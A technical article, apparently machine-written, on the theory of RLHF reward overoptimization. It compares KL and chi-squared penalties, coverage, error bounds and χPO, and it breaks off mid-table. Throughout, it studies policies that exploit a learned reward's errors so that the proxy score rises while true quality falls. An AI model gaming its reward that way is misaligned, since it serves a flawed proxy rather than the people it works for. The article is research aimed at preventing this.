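# KL Divergence, Chi-Squared Divergence and Support Constraints for Limiting Reward Extrapolation

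## Learned rewards and the data they are fitted to

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well under the reward model. Because the reward model learns from a limited set of answers, its scores may be wrong for answers unlike any in that set, and training can push the language model towards such answers. The usual safeguard is a penalty on distance from a starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Some theorists think this penalty is too weak and instead propose chi-squared divergence, a cap on how much more likely any answer can become, or a restriction to answers that the data support.

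*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) splits RLHF into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Developers now run RLHF as one stage of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

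### From comparisons to a trained policy

A policy π is a language model viewed as a probability distribution, where π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. To collect preference data, developers draw two responses to the same prompt from some distribution μ, and an annotator picks the better one. Often μ is the instruction-tuned model, which usually also serves as the reference policy π_ref, but it can be a different distribution. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data* that some earlier work sets μ equal to π_ref and some does not.

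The standard assumption about the annotator is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level. Fitting the reward model means choosing, from all the functions that a given neural network can express, the r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable. That is the r̂ which maximizes

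Σ log σ(r̂(x, y₊) − r̂(x, y₋)),

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs, y₊ is the response the annotator preferred and y₋ the other. A response that never occurs in a labelled pair contributes no term to this sum. Its score depends entirely on how the network generalizes from the responses that do occur.

The policy then trains on the fitted reward minus a penalty. It maximizes

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · D(π‖π_ref),

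where the expectation is over prompts and over responses drawn from π, D is some divergence from the reference policy, and β sets its weight. (Many papers use β for other constants too; here it is always this penalty coefficient.) When D is the KL divergence the best policy has a closed form, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give in their survey of preference learning:

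π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each extra β of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to the others, by e. Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves this formula for the reward, which comes out as β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) plus a constant for each prompt, and puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry fit in place of r̂. The policy therefore trains directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model and without generating new responses.

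### Why the reward goes wrong away from the data

The fit above favors accuracy on pairs drawn from μ. Optimization then changes the distribution of responses, and stronger optimization can make them less like the labelled ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's distribution.

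This gap can have two causes. The first is a shortage of data. If a kind of response appears in only a few comparisons, its estimated reward is noisy, and a policy trained to maximize estimated reward will tend to favor responses whose reward is overestimated. More comparisons fix this. The second is that the reward network may be unable to reproduce human judgement exactly, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) assume in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The network's best approximation on the starting model's responses then generally differs from its best approximation on the trained policy's responses, so training against the former can miss the optimal policy even with unlimited labels.

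Ackermann and his co-authors illustrate the point with a toy task that has a two-dimensional action, a bumpy true reward, and a reward network of only four hidden units. The network ranks pairs of actions well near the initial policy, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy moves, and the true reward improves for a while and then worsens. Refitting the reward model with more weight on pairs the current policy is likely to produce restores the accuracy, and three rounds bring the policy close to the optimum. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter language model, the same method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. The summarization result is weaker evidence that the reweighting caused the improvement. To keep the estimates stable, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. In a single-run comparison,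 much of the gain came from moving the reference policy of the KL penalty along with the policy.

Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's own responses would address both causes, but it is slow and expensive. Much of the theory therefore assumes a fixed dataset and looks for the best penalty.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when the score under the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which later work builds on. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score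 followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Overoptimization also occurs without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

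Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model as a judge to mark each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one graded the model on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge is not ground truth either, but *Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down and could not make it fall while the other judge's curve rises. The training judge was never fitted to pairwise comparisons, so overoptimization is not specific to rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry model. For the same reason, theorems about a reward's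 training data do not carry over to such judges without further argument.

How far one can safely optimize depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s. From M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than

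s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the starting policy, where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A KL budget much beyond log(pM) therefore buys nothing. A hundred times as many comparisons justifies only about 4.6 more units of KL, since ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, choosing the best of up to 8,192 sampled responses by proxy score. The peak gold reward grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M fitted about equally well (R² of 0.992 and 0.990), while M and √M fitted far worse. The model behind the bound assumes that a response outside the data is on average as good as any other, so a policy with a well-calibrated proxy stops improving when the data run out but does not get worse. For the gold score to fall, as it did in the experiments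 above, the proxy has to overrate the responses that the policy moves to.

### Four measures of distance

Every constraint on the policy starts from the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the factor by which training has made a response more or less likely. Take one prompt with three possible responses:

| Response | π_ref | π | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1/2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
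| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

With β = 1, this π is exactly the KL-regularized optimum for a reward model that scores C above B by ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and B above A by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Four quantities summarize how far it has moved:

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | average under π of ln(density ratio) | 0.3 ln ½ + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.4 ln 4 ≈ 0.35 |
| Chi-squared divergence | average under π of the density ratio, minus 1 | 0.3 · ½ + 0.3 · 1 + 0.4 · 4 − 1 = 1.05 |
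| Maximum density ratio | largest ratio over all responses | 4 |
| Probability outside the support | π's total probability on responses where π_ref is zero | 0 |

With many prompts, the two averages are also taken over prompts. The KL divergence used here is the "reverse" version, which puts the new policy first. Song and her co-authors stress that estimating it requires samples from the new policy, whereas estimating the forward version, KL(π_ref‖π), requires only samples from the reference. Some papers multiply the chi-squared divergence by 1/2, but the definition above omits this factor.

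The support of a distribution is the set of responses to which it gives nonzero probability. If π_ref were (0.6, 0.4, 0), response C would lie outside its support, and the other three measures would all be infinite. A language model's output layer gives every possible response some positive probability, so requiring responses to stay within the model's support excludes nothing. To exclude any response, a support constraint needs a threshold or has to use the support of the data instead of the model's.

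The first three measures come in a fixed order:

KL ≤ ln(1 + chi-squared) ≤ ln(maximum density ratio).

In the example, KL, ln(1 + chi-squared) and the log of the maximum density ratio satisfy 0.35 ≤ 0.72 ≤ 1.39. The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average density ratio under π is 1 + chi-squared. The second holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) places all three in one family, the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order. KL has order 1, ln(1 + chi-squared) has order 2, and the log of the maximum ratio has order infinity. The divergence never decreases as the order rises.

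All three expressions are equal when the density ratio is the same on every response the policy uses. For example, a policy that always answers C has a ratio of 10 on that response, so each expression equals ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The expressions differ when a few responses have very high ratios, because the logarithm in KL shrinks those ratios. This is why critics call KL too weak. In general, a small KL does not put an upper bound on the chi-squared divergence.

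### Coverage

The same ratio, with the data's distribution in the denominator, measures how much the data reveal about a policy. The coverage coefficient is the average density ratio under π:

C(π) = E[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

C(π) equals 1 when the policy matches the data and grows as the policy puts more probability where the data are sparse. If μ = π_ref, then C(π) is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, which gives 2.05 in the example. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same coefficient but defines the chi-squared divergence with a factor of 1/2, so there C(π) is 1 plus twice the divergence.

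Guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset differ mainly in which policies must have a small coefficient. Let π_c be a comparator, a good policy that the learner is meant to match, and let Π be the set of policies the learner might output.

- Single-policy coverage requires only that C(π_c) be small.
- All-policy coverage requires that the largest C(π) over every π in Π be small.

The number of comparisons a method needs grows with the relevant coverage coefficient. Methods that maximize the fitted reward without adjusting for its uncertainty generally need all-policy coverage, because errors in the fitted reward could make any poorly covered policy in Π score highest. A method that needs only single-policy coverage usually has to be pessimistic, which means scoring each policy by a low estimate of its reward and lowering that estimate further where there is less data.

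In the example the difference is modest. If π is the comparator, its coefficient is 2.05, and the worst policy, which always answers C, has a coefficient of 10. The coefficients can be far larger for whole passages of text. For a 200-token response in which each token has probability one half under μ, the policy that always produces this response has a coefficient of 2²⁰⁰, about 10⁶⁰, so no dataset could provide coverage in the all-policy sense. Song et al. use an even stricter condition that bounds the maximum ratio instead of the average. They also consider an intermediate condition that applies only to policies within a given KL distance of π_ref. For agents that act over many steps, the same ratios can compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and action.

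Coverage depends on μ, while the training penalty depends on π_ref, so the identity between C(π) and chi-squared fails when μ and π_ref differ. Suppose the comparisons in the example came from an older model with μ = (0.6, 0.39, 0.01), which almost never gave response C. The coverage coefficient of π rises from 2.05 to about 16.4, but every penalty computed from π_ref is unchanged.

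## Why a small KL divergence can hide a large reward error

A reward model's error can become large once the policy has moved away from the labelled responses, and the case against KL starts from this problem. In this section, as in most of the theorems, the labelled responses come from the reference policy (μ = π_ref).

### From error on the data to error under a new policy

Let e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r(x, y) be the fitted reward's error on one response, and let w(x, y) be the response's density ratio. The mean squared error (MSE) on the data is E_ref[e²], where E_ref averages over responses from π_ref. After training, we care about E_π[e], the amount by which the fitted reward overstates the new policy's average reward.

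1. Averaging over π is the same as averaging over π_ref with each response weighted by its density ratio, so E_π[e] = E_ref[w · e].
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product never exceeds the product of the two root mean squares, so |E_ref[w · e]| ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[e²].
3. By step 1 again, E_ref[w²] = E_π[w], and the average density ratio under π is 1 + chi-squared.

Together they give

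|E_π[e]| ≤ √((1 + chi-squared) · MSE).

The amplification factor is the square root of the coverage coefficient C(π). In the three-response example above, where C(π) = 2.05, the new policy's error is at most 1.43 times the root mean squared error on the data.

Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality when the error is proportional to the density ratio, so for every policy, some pattern of errors with the given MSE meets the bound exactly. No stronger bound follows from the MSE and the policy alone, which is the main theoretical reason for preferring chi-squared to other divergences here.

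*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves this bound for RLHF. The KL penalty does not appear in the bound because it is the same in the learned and true objectives, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The paper also splits the amplification factor into a part for the prompts and a part for the responses, which are multiplied together. If new prompts alone could double the error and new responses alone could raise it fiftyfold, the bound allows a hundredfold increase.

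Preference comparisons do not determine the absolute level of a reward, so this MSE cannot be measured directly from them. Huang and colleagues therefore state the bound for the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, one from π and one from π_ref. When both responses come from π_ref, the squared error in the fitted difference shrinks as 1/n with n comparisons, although the constant grows exponentially with the range of the reward. When one response comes from π, keeping the error at a fixed level requires the number of comparisons to grow in proportion to C(π).

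*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives a bound of similar form for developers who can choose which responses to label. One term is the reward's remaining error on the labelled responses, and the other is a coverage factor. If rewards are bounded, the error term is too, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large, so the paper focuses on choosing responses to label that reduce it.

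### One rare response

Suppose the reference policy gives some bad response with probability one in a million. The fitted reward is 1 too high on that response and correct on all others, so the MSE is 10⁻⁶ and its square root is 0.001. Suppose a new policy gives the bad response with probability 5% and scales down all other probabilities by the same factor. The density ratio is 50,000 on the bad response and 0.95 elsewhere.

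| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.05 · ln 50,000 + 0.95 · ln 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.05 · 50,000 + 0.95 · 0.95 − 1 | 2,499.9 |
| Bound on the reward error | √2,500.9 · 0.001 | 0.05001 |
| Actual reward error | 0.05 · 1 | 0.05 |

The bound exceeds the actual error by about 0.02%. KL stays small because the logarithm turns a ratio of 50,000 into 10.8, and 5% of 10.8 is about half a nat (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). Chi-squared is large because it averages the ratio itself. The same calculation applies to a whole class of responses, such as every answer containing a phrase that the reward model overrates, provided training raises the probability of every response in the class by the same factor.

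The labelled data would probably not reveal the error. A set of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses, and the chance that none of them is the bad one is 82%. A held-out test set of the same size would miss it just as often, and if both missed it, the measured error would be zero on both. But about one in twenty of the trained policy's responses is now the bad one, so anybody who reads a few dozen samples has a good chance of seeing it. The theorems assume that nobody inspects these samples, or at least that nobody labels them.

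### What a KL bound needs to know about the error

A KL budget does limit the error under some conditions. To find them, take any function f of the response and define a tilted policy

π_f(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(f(x, y)) / Z, with Z = E_ref[exp(f)].

Writing out KL(π‖π_f) for one prompt and rearranging gives an identity:

E_π[f] − KL(π‖π_ref) = ln Z − KL(π‖π_f).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side cannot exceed ln Z, and it equals ln Z only when π = π_f. Now set f = λe for some positive number λ and divide by λ:

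E_π[e] ≤ (KL(π‖π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(λe)]) / λ.

This bound is the KL counterpart of the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, and it holds for every λ. It replaces the MSE with E_ref[exp(λe)], an exponential moment of the error. One large error on a rare response can contribute more to this moment than all other responses combined.

If the errors are normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean zero and standard deviation s, the logarithm of the exponential moment is λ²s²/2. The best choice of λ then gives a bound of s · √(2 · KL). (The expression s · √(2K) in the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues has the same origin.) With s = 0.001 and a KL of 0.5, the policy's error is at most 0.001. In the rare-response example, the root mean squared error is also 0.001, but the policy's error can reach 0.05 at the same KL. Because the MSE is the same in both cases, a developer cannot use it to tell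 which case applies.

No formula that uses only KL and MSE can bound a policy's average reward error, because that error can grow without limit while both stay fixed. If the MSE stays at 10⁻⁶, the error on the bad response can be larger when the response is rarer. It can be about 32 at a reference probability of 10⁻⁹, and 1,000 at 10⁻¹². A policy with a KL budget of 0.5 can then have an average reward error of about 0.97 in the first case and 22 in the second. With a chi-squared budget of 1 instead, the error is about 0.001 in both cases.

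*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers the extreme case of heavy-tailed errors, for which every exponential moment is infinite. If the learned reward has such a tail under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, yet their true quality may be no better than that policy's. The theorem does not show that training would find such a policy, and it does not apply to rewards with a bounded range. The two open reward models that the paper tested looked mostly light-tailed.

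Exponential moments also appear in *PoEM* (2026), which uses existing policies to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning on a new reward. The KL divergence between the predicted policy and the true KL-regularized optimum is ln E[exp(δ/β)] − E[δ]/β, where δ is the difference between the rewards these two policies optimize. The first term can be large even when the average fit on a calibration set is good. But if δ varies by at most Δ across the responses to a prompt, the divergence is at most Δ²/(8β²).

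### The same budget with a rarer response

Real reward models often have a bounded range, so the error on a single response cannot grow to 1,000. To see how much a better reward model helps under a KL constraint, suppose that more data removes the common errors and leaves only a rarer one, still of size 1. The table shows the highest probability that a policy can give the bad response under each budget.

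| Reference probability of the bad response | Largest share at KL = 0.5 | Largest share at chi-squared = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 0.10% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.1% | 0.0032% |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.2% | 0.0001% |

Between the first two rows, the MSE falls by a factor of 1,000 and its square root by a factor of 32. The policy's possible error also falls by a factor of 32 under the chi-squared budget, but by a factor of only 1.65 under the KL budget. The error falls so little under the KL budget because giving a share α of the policy's probability to a response with reference probability q adds roughly α · ln(α/q) to the divergence, and this term grows only logarithmically as q shrinks. For this KL budget to limit the share to 1%, q would have to be about 7 × 10⁻²⁵.

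Probabilities that small are normal for long texts. The 200-token response described earlier has a reference probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. A KL budget of 0.5 lets the policy produce it 0.38% of the time, but a chi-squared budget of 1 limits its probability to about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so in practice the policy never produces it.

For broad changes, the KL limit in this comparison is stricter than the chi-squared limit. A policy that discards the worse half of the reference policy's responses and doubles the probability of the rest has a chi-squared divergence of exactly 1 and a KL divergence of 0.69, so it meets the chi-squared limit but exceeds the KL limit. The two constraints therefore differ in which changes they allow, not just in how strict they are. A large change concentrated on a few responses can have about the same KL divergence as a moderate change spread over many.

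The KL penalty can be even weaker in practice, because training code usually estimates KL from sampled responses and often clips each log density ratio at some threshold to stabilize the estimate. With a threshold of 5, the penalty on the policy in the first example drops from 0.49 to 0.20, because the bad response's log ratio of 10.8 counts only as 5. Tang and colleagues analyze how a lower threshold reduces sampling noise but changes the objective in a way that more samples do not correct.

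### How KL-regularized training reaches such responses

So far the bad policy has been one that a KL budget merely permits. The identity above also shows what KL-regularized training aims for. Setting f = r̂/β and multiplying by β gives

E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π_f).

Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes when π = π_f. This proves the closed form given earlier, an exponential tilt of the reference policy with density ratio exp(r̂/β)/Z. If the fitted reward lies between 0 and R, then Z lies between 1 and exp(R/β), and the density ratio lies between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β). It comes close to the upper limit when a rare response scores R and nearly everything else scores 0, since Z is then close to 1. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 485 million. (Adding a chi-squared penalty brings it down to the order of 1 + R/β, or about 21.)

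In the one-in-a-million example, suppose the fitted reward is 1 higher for the bad response than for every other response. The optimal policy gives the bad response 2.2% of its probability at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 0.07 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. A developer who lowers β gradually would see little wrong for a long time, and then the bad response would quickly gain almost all the probability.

Song and colleagues give a similar construction for DPO in an appendix. One response has reference probability 1/n⁴, and DPO's implicit reward overrates it by n, so the mean squared error is only 1/n². They prove that the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), can still become arbitrarily large as n grows. For n = 20, β = 1 and responses that are truly all equally good, the root mean squared error is 0.05, but the tilted policy gives the overrated response 99.97% of the time, so the average error under that policy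 is almost 20.

A larger β limits the damage but also holds back real improvement. Huang et al. argue that DPO falls unacceptably short of the policy one wants to match unless β shrinks as a power of the number of comparisons, n, and the maximum density ratio, exp(R/β), then grows faster than any power of n. If R = 1 and β = 1/√n, for example, 10,000 comparisons would give β = 0.01 and a maximum density ratio of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, which would make a sample-size guarantee containing that factor useless.

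*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the same dilemma can arise without any reward error. It studies REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response. Getting within ε of the best reward requires a KL penalty weight of order ε. At that weight, training can first make the optimal responses much rarer, and the penalty strongly counteracts this only after their probability has fallen exponentially. The resulting lower bound is exponential in 1/√ε, even when the starting model covers the optimal responses well.

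Chi-squared divergence does not obviously solve this second problem, since both it and KL divergence penalize dropped responses only slightly. Removing responses that make up 10% of the reference policy's probability and scaling up the rest gives a KL divergence of 0.105 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.11.

A more general objection is that penalizing distance does not improve the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL a "last-resort hedge" that limits how far the policy can follow a wrong reward, and proposes correcting the reward instead. The objection applies equally to chi-squared penalties and density-ratio caps. The paper also cites large training runs that work without any KL penalty, but one of them uses rule-based rewards rather than a reward model fitted to preferences, so that example gives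 little reason to drop the penalty for learned rewards.

### Why the data have to cover every policy

The error bound applies to one policy at a time. A guarantee for a learning method has to cover whichever policy the method ends up choosing. Write J(π) for a policy's true average reward and Ĵ(π) for its average fitted reward. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest fitted reward and π_c the comparator. The shortfall splits into three parts:

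J(π_c) − J(π̂) = [J(π_c) − Ĵ(π_c)] + [Ĵ(π_c) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle part is at most zero because π̂ maximizes the fitted reward. Applying the error bound to the other two gives

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ (√C(π_c) + √C(π̂)) · √MSE.

The data may well cover a sensible comparator policy, but C(π̂) depends on where the fitted reward is too high, so a method without pessimism needs all-policy coverage. According to Huang et al., a bound of this kind cannot be improved for methods without pessimism, which they say include DPO.

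Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a small example in which the problem never goes away. There are four actions, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

| Action | Features that matter | True reward | Appears in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | first and second | −0.9 | in n − 1 comparisons |
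| a₂ | first | −1 | in all n comparisons |
| a₃ | none | 0 | in 1 comparison |
| a₄ | second | 0.1 | never |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 pit a₁ against a₂, and one pits a₂ against a₃. The true weight on the first feature is −1, and only the comparison of a₂ with a₃ gives information about it. With probability 27%, the annotator picks a₂, the worse of the two. The fit then gives the first feature a positive weight, a₁ and a₂ appear better than a₄, and the policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 1. Extra comparisons between a₁ and a₂ do not help, because both actions have the first feature, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n. A pessimistic method marks down a₁ and a₂ because their rewards depend on this barely tested weight, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

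This theorem supports pessimism more clearly than it supports choosing chi-squared over KL. The best action, a₄, never occurs in the data, and the pessimistic method can select it only because a₁ and a₂ differ in exactly the feature that a₄ has. Because a₄ has an infinite density ratio relative to the data, a KL penalty, a chi-squared penalty and a support constraint would all rule it out. The theorem also predates DPO and concerns a policy with no penalty, although DPO approaches such a policy as β goes to zero. Zhu and colleagues regard a penalty for leaving the original policy as one practical way to introduce pessimism, and present their analysis as a rationale for it.

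Song et al. analyze DPO directly. They assume that its implicit reward, β times the log density ratio plus a constant, has a mean squared error of at most ε² on responses from the reference policy. This assumption is generous because comparisons don't determine the reward's absolute level. They then take three responses, only the first two of which the reference policy produces, and construct the following policy.

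1. Start from the true KL-regularized optimum, which gives all its probability to the first two responses.
2. Lower the implicit reward of both by ε. The mean squared error is then exactly ε², so the policy satisfies the assumption.
3. Lowering the implicit reward by ε multiplies each response's probability by exp(−ε/β). The two probabilities now add up to less than one.
4. The remaining probability has to go to the third response, where the reference probability is zero. The KL divergence is infinite, and the regularized objective is minus infinity.

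With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response receives 9.5% of the probability. DPO's loss contains only labelled responses, so nothing in it lowers this probability. Song et al. prove a similar result for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. They also prove the converse for DPO. If the density ratio of every policy is at most some constant C_max, DPO's shortfall is at most of order C_max · ε. All-policy coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient in their setting.

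The lower bound of minus infinity is less alarming than it sounds, because the infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term of the objective. The true reward is bounded, so moving 9.5% of the probability to a poor response lowers the expected reward by at most 9.5% of the reward's range. A real language model would also give the third response a small positive reference probability. If that probability were 10⁻⁹, nearly the same policy would still satisfy the assumption, because the large error on that response would add only a few billionths to the mean squared error. The KL would then be finite, and so would the loss. The construction shows that such a policy is consistent with a good fit, but not how often training would produce it.

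Online RLHF fares better in the same analysis because it samples from the current policy during training, which exposes responses outside the labelled data to the KL penalty. If the fitted reward never exceeds R in absolute value, the trained policy's KL is at most 2R/β. The data then have to cover only policies within that KL ball around the reference policy, and the shortfall is of order ε times the largest density ratio among them. Song and her co-authors set out to prove this separation between online RLHF and offline methods such as DPO, which need coverage of all policies.

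But the KL ball can be very large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on KL is 20. A policy within that limit can give a response with reference probability 2 × 10⁻⁹ every time, or one with reference probability 10⁻¹⁸ half the time. Song et al. acknowledge this and calculate that, within a KL limit of K, the density ratio can reach about exp(K/p) for a response to which the policy gives probability p. For the same reason, they conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for online RLHF with a KL penalty, but they leave the proof to future work.

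Their experiments test the more modest claim that DPO's offline loss controls KL poorly. They modified DPO by adding a KL penalty computed on freshly sampled responses, then compared this version with standard DPO on summarization, using GPT-4 as the judge and three random seeds per result.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
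| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO with online KL penalty | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO with online KL penalty | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The reduction in KL is far larger than the variation between seeds. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviations are about 2.5 percentage points. Even the lowest KL in the table, 27.1 nats for summaries of at most 53 tokens, is more than fifty times the budget in the rare-response example. Much of this KL may come from harmless changes in wording, but a policy with the same KL could always give a response that the reference policy produces once in about 570 billion attempts.

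## Chi-squared preference optimization

A KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the density ratio, while the reward error can grow with the ratio itself. Huang and colleagues therefore added the ratio to the penalty in chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which they introduced in 2024 and presented at ICLR in 2025. Like DPO, χPO trains directly on labelled pairs, and the two differ mainly in one function inside the loss.

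### From a penalty to a loss

DPO works because one can read the reward off the KL-regularized optimum. To find a similar formula for other penalties, write the penalty for one prompt as

β · Σ π_ref(y) · f(w(y)),

where the sum runs over responses, w(y) is the density ratio and f is a convex function. Choosing f(w) = w ln w gives the KL divergence, and f(w) = ½(w − 1)² gives half the chi-squared divergence. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains as much reward as it adds in penalty. For every response with positive probability, this means

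r(y) = β · f′(w(y)) + c,

where f′ is the derivative of f and c is the same for all responses to the prompt. For KL, f′(w) is ln w + 1, which gives DPO's formula.

For chi-squared, f′(w) is w − 1. Moving the constant into c gives w(y) = (r(y) − c)/β, which is negative for any response with a reward below c. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the optimal policy gives those responses a probability of exactly zero.

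The earlier three-response example shows the effect, with rewards of 0, ln 2 and ln 8 for A, B and C, and β = 0.25.

| Response | π_ref | KL penalty | Half chi-squared | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.987 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

With the chi-squared penalty alone, the policy gives zero probability to A, the reference policy's most common response. A's reward is below the threshold c, about 0.41 here, and the policy would be the same whether that reward were 0.4 or −100. The policy therefore doesn't determine A's reward, so DPO's substitution fails.

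Huang and colleagues repair this by adding a KL term. The mixed penalty has f(w) = ½(w − 1)² + w ln w, and its derivative is w + ln w. Because ln w falls to minus infinity as w approaches zero, even a very low reward corresponds to some positive density ratio. The formula r(y) = β(w + ln w) + c then holds for every response. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry fit cancels c and leaves the χPO objective, which is to maximize

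Σ log σ(clip[β · φ(w(x, y₊)) − β · φ(w(x, y₋))]), with φ(w) = w + ln w.

The function φ is called the link. DPO has the same objective with φ(w) = ln w and no clipping. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, clipping limits the difference in brackets to the range from −2R to 2R. This stops a pair with an extreme density ratio from having an unlimited effect on the loss, and it does not distort a correct fit because true reward differences never exceed R.

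The extra w increases the reward gap implied by a given policy. Suppose a policy multiplies the preferred response's probability by 4 and halves the other's. The implied reward gap is 2.08β under DPO and 5.58β under χPO. A χPO policy therefore needs to move less from the reference policy to produce the same gap.

The KL term is there only to keep probabilities above zero. Its weight can be any positive fraction γ of β, and the theoretical guarantee changes only by a small constant factor.

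### How large the density ratio can become

Density ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so at least one response has a ratio of at most 1 and hence a link value of at most 1. Other link values can be at most R/β higher, so none exceeds 1 + R/β. Since φ(w) ≥ w when w ≥ 1, every density ratio of the optimal policy is also at most 1 + R/β. The table compares the resulting limits for R = 1.

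| β | Largest ratio, KL penalty | Largest ratio, mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 8.8 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 96 |

In the earlier example, the bad response had a reference probability of one in a million. With β = 0.05, the KL-regularized optimum gave that response 99.8% of the time, while the mixed penalty limits it to 0.0018%. β would have to fall to about 0.0001 for the bad response to reach 1%.

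### When the data cannot identify the reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. With n comparisons in the dataset, the reference policy gives a safe response half the time, a good response and a bad response with probability 1/(2n) each, and a poor response otherwise. The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the good and bad responses.

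With n = 10, the comparisons contain 20 responses, and the chance that none of them is the good or the bad one is about 12%. In that case both reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The table shows what happens then at β = 0.1.

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | π_ref | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
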